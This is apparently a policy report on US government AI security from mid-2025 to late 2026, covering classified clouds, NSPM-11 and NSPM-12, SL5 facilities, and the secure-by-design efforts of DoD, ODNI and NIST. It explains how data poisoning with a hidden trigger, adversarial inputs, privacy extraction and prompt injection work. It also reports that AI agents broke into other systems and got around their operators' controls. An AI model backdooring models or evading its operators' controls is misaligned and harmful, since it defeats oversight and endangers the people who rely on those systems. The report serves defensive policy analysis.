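The clearest new result on classified computing came from the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to the Wilson Center, it launched its first agency-wide cloud that can process Secret/Restricted Data, a category covering nuclear weapons information. The agency says several groups use the cloud and share tools on it. It publishes no figures on use or performance, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed how weapons scientists work or has mostly replaced older systems.

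Commercial companies also run classified clouds, and already did before the plan. Amazon opened one for the CIA in 2014. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for intelligence agencies in 2024. Later that year, Palantir and Amazon made Anthropic's Claude available on networks approved for Secret data. The Department of War's agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 continued this approach.

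To put a model on such a cloud, the developer gives a copy of the weights to the cloud company, which runs the model on computers with no internet connection. Cleared employees maintain the computers, and new versions pass through controlled transfer points. Isolation also helps agencies meet NSPM-11's rule that companies must get the government's approval before changing a system the military depends on, since the developer can't update the model remotely.

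The arrangement requires the agency, the cloud company and the developer to trust one another, which Guo and Tomlinson call the "Trust Dilemma" of shared computing. The agency doesn't want the other two to read its questions, the developer doesn't want anyone to copy its weights, and the cloud company has to protect its machines from both. Chips that keep data encrypted while in use would help all three, but the weaknesses that Thiergart and colleagues found in commercial chips apply here too.

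The Energy Department is also offering federal land for data centers. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the Action Plan, and has since selected four for a first round. The National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, for a data center with its own power supply. By late August 2026 they had not signed a final lease, and permits and security reviews were still outstanding.

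Locating a data center at a nuclear site doesn't by itself make it highly secure. Distance and guards make physical intrusion harder, but they don't stop network attacks or replace vetting of the tenant's engineers. Trump's July 2025 permitting order sets no conditions on how tenants protect their models, so unless the lease does, a data center on federal land may have the same security as one in a suburban business park.

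### The computing roadmap and NSPM-12

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to develop a roadmap for advanced computing in coordination with the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director. The roadmap "should" include commissioning high-security AI facilities and setting up a range for testing AI in national security work, subject to the availability of appropriations. The White House fact sheet describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of such facilities, which overstates an instruction to write a plan.

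The budget director's involvement helps because that office decides which projects go into the president's budget request, but Congress still has to provide the money. From October 1 the government operated under the stopgap law that ran to December 11. Such laws normally bar the military from starting new projects, so facilities that needed new money would probably have had to wait even if officials finished the roadmap on time. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the roadmap would also need sustained resources and cooperation among agencies. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap, and details of future intelligence facilities could be classified.

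The same commentary interprets NSPM-11's promise to close the gap between public and classified AI as an admission that secrecy and slow purchasing had left the military behind. Section 4(f) of the memorandum orders agencies to begin exchanging data and models across separate secure networks by October 3. This would save each agency from preparing its own copies, but it would also make the networks harder to isolate, because each transfer point gives an attacker another possible route.

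The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which followed later in June, covers the cybersecurity of all national security systems, not only AI. Under the memorandum, a committee with members from the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, the budget office and the NSA sets rules that agencies must follow. The NSA's director can issue emergency directives to agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service had found a flaw in a classified cloud's AI servers, its director could order the responsible agency to act.

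The memorandum gave the committee 90 days, until September, to identify changes needed in its 2022 cloud security policy and to report, in coordination with the NSPM-11 roadmap, on classified cloud services for civilian agencies. The committee had 120 days, until October, to ask cloud companies for recommended security settings, which it would then judge for itself. This last task excludes clouds for the most tightly restricted intelligence, and the CIA's commercial cloud is subject to negotiation. Nextgov's commentary *NSPM-12* (2026) called the 90-day window for the cloud policy tight but praised the memorandum for naming officials and setting hard deadlines.

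NSPM-12 could also make NIST's work matter more. By law, NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without the approval of the officials responsible for those systems, so the draft on AI data centers does not itself govern most of the sites the Action Plan was aimed at. NSPM-12 now requires national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's standards unless the committee decides otherwise, and lets the committee adapt those standards. If NIST finishes controls for AI data centers, the committee could add the missing protections and make the result binding on agencies, though not on developers' own training sites.

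### Whether government sites would protect companies too

Developers keep their own copies of the models they supply, so government sites could help them only through shared designs and suppliers. How much this helps depends on how similar the two kinds of site are. The Action Plan's high standard applies to centers where agencies deploy models. A deployed model changes rarely, so an agency can accept slow, controlled updates and a short list of approved programs. In a training center, engineers change their code every day and constantly bring in new data, so the same rules could stop a company's research.

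Government purchases could help most with chips. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make the key hardware. If agencies, cloud companies and developers all asked for the same protections, a chip maker would have one specification to meet and a larger market. A test range might also let officials try to steal a model from a realistic copy of a data center, although NSPM-11 doesn't describe that use. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI laboratories.

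Shared standards would help even before the chips improve. The foundation found that developers now either treat a training center like an ordinary data center or improvise controls, and that outsiders have no consistent way to assess the result. With a common standard, an auditor could compare two companies, and a builder could reuse one design. In an essay for IFP, a think tank that promotes scientific progress, one of RAND's authors proposes going further, with a national "sprint" toward SL5. Leaving each company to work out the design alone would waste time, since a building or a chip takes years to change.

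In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but note that this doesn't imply agreement with the whole document. Joining a working group is much easier for a company than cutting its researchers off from the internet, and Anthropic was still only testing isolated workspaces in October 2026. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to adopt it now.

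In response to the objection about cost, Thiergart and colleagues say they expect SL5 to matter most when a company is close to automating AI research. At that point the company would earn more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it, so a slow outside connection would lose it less revenue. This answers the concern about lost sales better than the concern about competition, because a few months' lead would also be worth most at that point. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a company that waited until then to switch on SL5 might have the model before the protection was ready.

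After the incidents of summer 2026, fear of the models may persuade companies to strengthen security sooner than fear of spies would. Thiergart and colleagues, like Guo and Tomlinson, treat AI systems as possible insiders, and a hardware limit on outgoing data would restrain those systems without disrupting most research. Companies are less likely to accept full isolation while competitors do without it. The government could make them more willing by sharing the cost, or by requiring the same protection from every developer that sells it AI, but neither NSPM-11 nor NSPM-12 orders agencies to do either for companies' own training sites.

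## Secure-by-design AI in government, July 2025 to December 2026

Isolated networks and guarded buildings make a model hard to steal, but they don't help if an attacker corrupted the model before it arrived or can fool it with a carefully chosen input. For these dangers, the Action Plan's secure-by-design recommendations asked the Defense Department to keep refining its AI frameworks and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish a standard on AI assurance. There is little public evidence that either happened. NIST's civilian work is easier to follow, although much of it was still in draft in 2026.

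### Poisoned data, altered inputs and leaked secrets

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model learns something false. Suppose the Army trains a model to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs and buys some of the pictures from a contractor. An attacker adds a few hundred pictures of missile launchers with a blue square painted on the roof, labeled "truck". The model still recognizes ordinary launchers and passes its tests, because no test picture contains a blue square. The enemy can then paint blue squares on its own launchers so that the model identifies them as trucks.

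An attacker who can't reach the training data can alter the finished model's input. A simple classifier might add up a small contribution from each of a million pixels and report a launcher when the total is above zero. If a photograph's total is 5, an attacker can change every pixel slightly, lowering each contribution by 0.00001. The total then falls by 10, to −5, and the classifier misses the launcher, though a person would see no difference in the photograph. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many are vulnerable to the same accumulation of tiny changes. For a language model, the altered input can be an instruction hidden in a web page, as in the hijacking technique CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

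In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to recover its training data. If an agency trains a model on reports from informants, someone who isn't cleared to read them might type the opening words of a report and get the rest, including a name.

The Action Plan groups data poisoning and privacy attacks together as "adversarial inputs". NIST's taxonomy of attacks, finished in March 2025, separates them, which is more useful to a defender. A filter that checks users' questions may stop a hidden instruction, but it does nothing about false information the model has already learned.

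### What protection means at each stage

The Army's team would first have to record where each picture came from and keep a digital fingerprint of it, so that it could detect later changes. These records wouldn't reveal the blue squares, but if someone discovered the squares, the team could find every picture from that contractor and retrain the model without those pictures.

During training, the team would limit who can change the pictures, labels and code, and require a second person to approve changes. An agency that trains a model on secret reports could also leave out any that some users aren't cleared to see, so that the model can't reveal them. Leaving them out makes the model less useful to analysts who are cleared for those reports, so the agency may prefer to train separate models for different groups.

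Before release, people who didn't build the model would try to break it. This works better against altered inputs than against poisoning, because testers can generate thousands of altered inputs but would have to guess a poisoned model's trigger. Once the model is in use, the team would give it only the access it needs, have a person confirm important decisions, watch for sudden drops in accuracy, and keep an earlier version to go back to.

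The July 2025 Action Plan applied this idea beyond the military. In a passage on critical infrastructure reproduced by AGORA, the White House wrote that all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be secure by design and able to detect shifts in its own performance, but it did not assign any agency to check this.

### The Defense Department's frameworks

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, ordered its offices to apply them in 2021, and published a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in 2022. Its Chief Digital and AI Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. The toolkit takes a project team through questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and monitoring, and suggests tools for answering them. A version for generative AI came out before the Action Plan.

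In January 2026 the department changed direction with a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reports that its section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and begins with an attack on diversity programs and "social ideology". That objection is unrelated to whether a model resists poisoned data. The 2020 principles also required AI to be reliable, secure and well tested, and the department could keep those requirements while dropping the one on fairness.

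In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) also wrote that it would "re-focus" the responsible office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, starting with seven projects in fiscal year 2026. None of them revises the toolkits. The closest is a project on AI agents, which GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes as deploying secure agents and creating a standard playbook for their use. Such a playbook could replace part of the generative AI toolkit.

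It is unclear whether the department revised, replaced or dropped the toolkits. The Department of the Air Force still listed the Implementation Pathway on its website in late March 2026, two months after the new strategy. On November 18 the department renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Judging by its seven urgent projects, the office seems unlikely to refine the toolkits steadily, as the Action Plan had recommended. Congress had separately ordered the department in December 2025 to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its own AI, so security did not depend entirely on the toolkits.

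### The intelligence agencies' missing standard

Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on January 17, 2025, three days before she left office. These directives set policy for all the intelligence agencies, and standards issued under them supply the technical detail. For example, the standards under Directive 705 on secure rooms include rules for building the walls.

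ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already includes some rules on assurance. Agencies must audit their AI, test it for unexpected changes in performance and list each model in a central registry. Staff need advance approval from their agency's chief AI officer to attack the agency's own AI, for instance to test it. To address privacy attacks, each agency must also judge whether a model could reveal classified data that it has processed. If so, the model's output normally carries the highest classification of any data it has processed, so even public facts could be marked Top Secret unless existing guidance allows a lower marking.

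The directive doesn't specify which attacks testers should try, how often, or what counts as a pass. An assurance standard could specify these, and the directive makes the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer responsible for issuing standards.

No such standard was public by late July 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, has nothing under Directive 505 and includes a note that intelligence policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, has no standard there either. Both lists cover only public documents, so ODNI may have issued a classified standard. It could also have published one after July.

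Eighteen months without a standard is not unusual, though the Action Plan had singled out the AI standard as a priority. According to the federation's list, the first standard on supply-chain risk took almost two years, while the construction standards for secure rooms came out less than four months after their directive in 2010.

ODNI was writing other AI rules in the meantime. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tasks. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* described standards for using AI in cyber defense as already achieved, while ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* still described the work as unfinished in August. These reports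 cover rules that encourage the use of AI, and don't mention a standard for assuring that the AI itself is secure.

NSPM-11 made the task harder. Directive 505 requires a risk framework that includes the minimum practices from Biden's 2024 memorandum and its companion document, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, after which agencies had to bring their rules into line. An assurance standard written before June would probably have needed rewriting. This may explain a delay in the second half of 2026, but not the delay during the eleven months between the Action Plan and NSPM-11.

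### NIST's overlays, profile and work on agents

An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as limiting each user's access and reviewing logs, to one kind of system. NIST had already done this for supercomputers. It began a project on overlays for AI shortly before the Action Plan and published a concept paper on August 14, 2025. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the overlays were to cover risks to a model's training, deployment and outputs, with separate versions for different uses, including AI agents.

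NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an outline for organizations that use predictive AI, with comments due by February 13. Predictive AI models classify or forecast, like the Army's vehicle recognizer. At the end of May, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) still listed only the taxonomy of attacks among its related publications, and no overlay. NIST says private organizations can adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. National security agencies may have less choice under NSPM-12.

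The cybersecurity profile for AI is broader and less technical. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework lists results that any organization should aim for, such as knowing what systems it has, detecting intrusions and recovering from them. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies those results to AI and also covers using AI for defense. A hospital could use it to check that its list of systems includes its AI models and that someone knows how to restore them after an attack.

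NIST published the preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, took comments until January 30, 2026, and held a workshop that January. It planned to publish a full public draft next. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to consider the profile when writing its own AI security requirements, because the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory for contractors (Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*). Following the profile, which is voluntary, could then become a condition of selling AI to the military.

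CAISI worked on AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act as well as answer questions. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure them, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. In October, after agents had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices cover agents that act to get around their operators' controls without being instructed to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

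These practices were final, and NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation on incident response, not the one on secure-by-design AI. They deal mostly with what to do after something has gone wrong.

### Sections 5(e) and 5(f) of NSPM-11

Trump's June 2026 memorandum set the national security agencies a deadline for similar work. Section 5(e) gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, along with guidance establishing baseline security practices. Section 5(f) set the same deadline for standard methods of testing AI, including ways to confirm that high-security systems still meet their requirements after they enter service.

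Shared testing methods would save agencies from repeating one another's work. Without them, the Army might test a model with a hundred altered photographs and the CIA might test the same model with a hundred thousand, and neither could rely on the other's result. But attackers could learn from a fully published method which attacks the testers don't try, so the memorandum allows different levels of classification.

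Officials had to send both documents to the White House for review before publication, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that review. They could therefore have met the October 3 deadline without publishing either document, and it is unclear whether they issued either one. Crowell & Moring expected this part of the memorandum to affect what agencies buy (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). Agency purchasing is also the main way it could affect developers.

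### Whether secure-by-design rules stop spies

R Street welcomed the Action Plan's cybersecurity measures, including the two on secure-by-design AI, as a way of "protecting our breakthroughs". Some secure-by-design controls do this, but most protect a model's users from manipulation without reducing its developer's exposure to theft.

| Measure | Effect on manipulation | Effect on an insider or thief at a developer |
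|---|---|---|
| Records of where training data came from | Help a team find and remove poisoned data | Almost none |
| Tests with altered inputs | Find weaknesses before an enemy does | None |
| Limits on what a model reveals | Protect private or secret training data | Protect that data, but not weights or methods |
| Monitoring of users' questions | Can catch repeated attacks | Can reveal distillation |
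| Limits on who can read or change data, code and weights | Make poisoning harder | Make copying and sabotage harder |
| Isolation and shutdown of AI agents | Contain an agent that an attacker has hijacked | Block theft through an agent, but not by a person |

The access controls in NIST's catalogue are the most useful against theft, and NIST planned to apply them to AI developers. NIST (2025) proposed linking the catalogue to two documents written for those companies. One recommends protecting model weights from unauthorized access, and the other, a draft from CAISI, includes guidance on managing the risk of model theft. But NIST described the link as "resources pending", so the part of the project most relevant to espionage had no assured funding.

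Section 5(e) could also cover theft. The White House defined AI security in NSPM-11 as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. The baseline practices are for the national security agencies, though, and would apply to a developer's own computers only through a contract.

The rest of this work would matter little in a case like Linwei Ding's theft from Google, because no test for poisoned data or altered inputs would have detected him copying documents. The documents discussed here have even less to do with the recorder at OpenAI.

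Secure-by-design measures matter more against an insider who wants to sabotage a model. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer who prepares training data at a company that sells to the military. She adds a few hundred false examples that give the model a hidden weakness. Limits on outgoing data don't stop her because she steals nothing. Once the company delivers the model to a guarded government building, testers would have to guess the trigger to find the weakness. The best chance to stop her is at the company, when a colleague reviews the change. The agency can require that review in its contract, but it can't add it after the model arrives.
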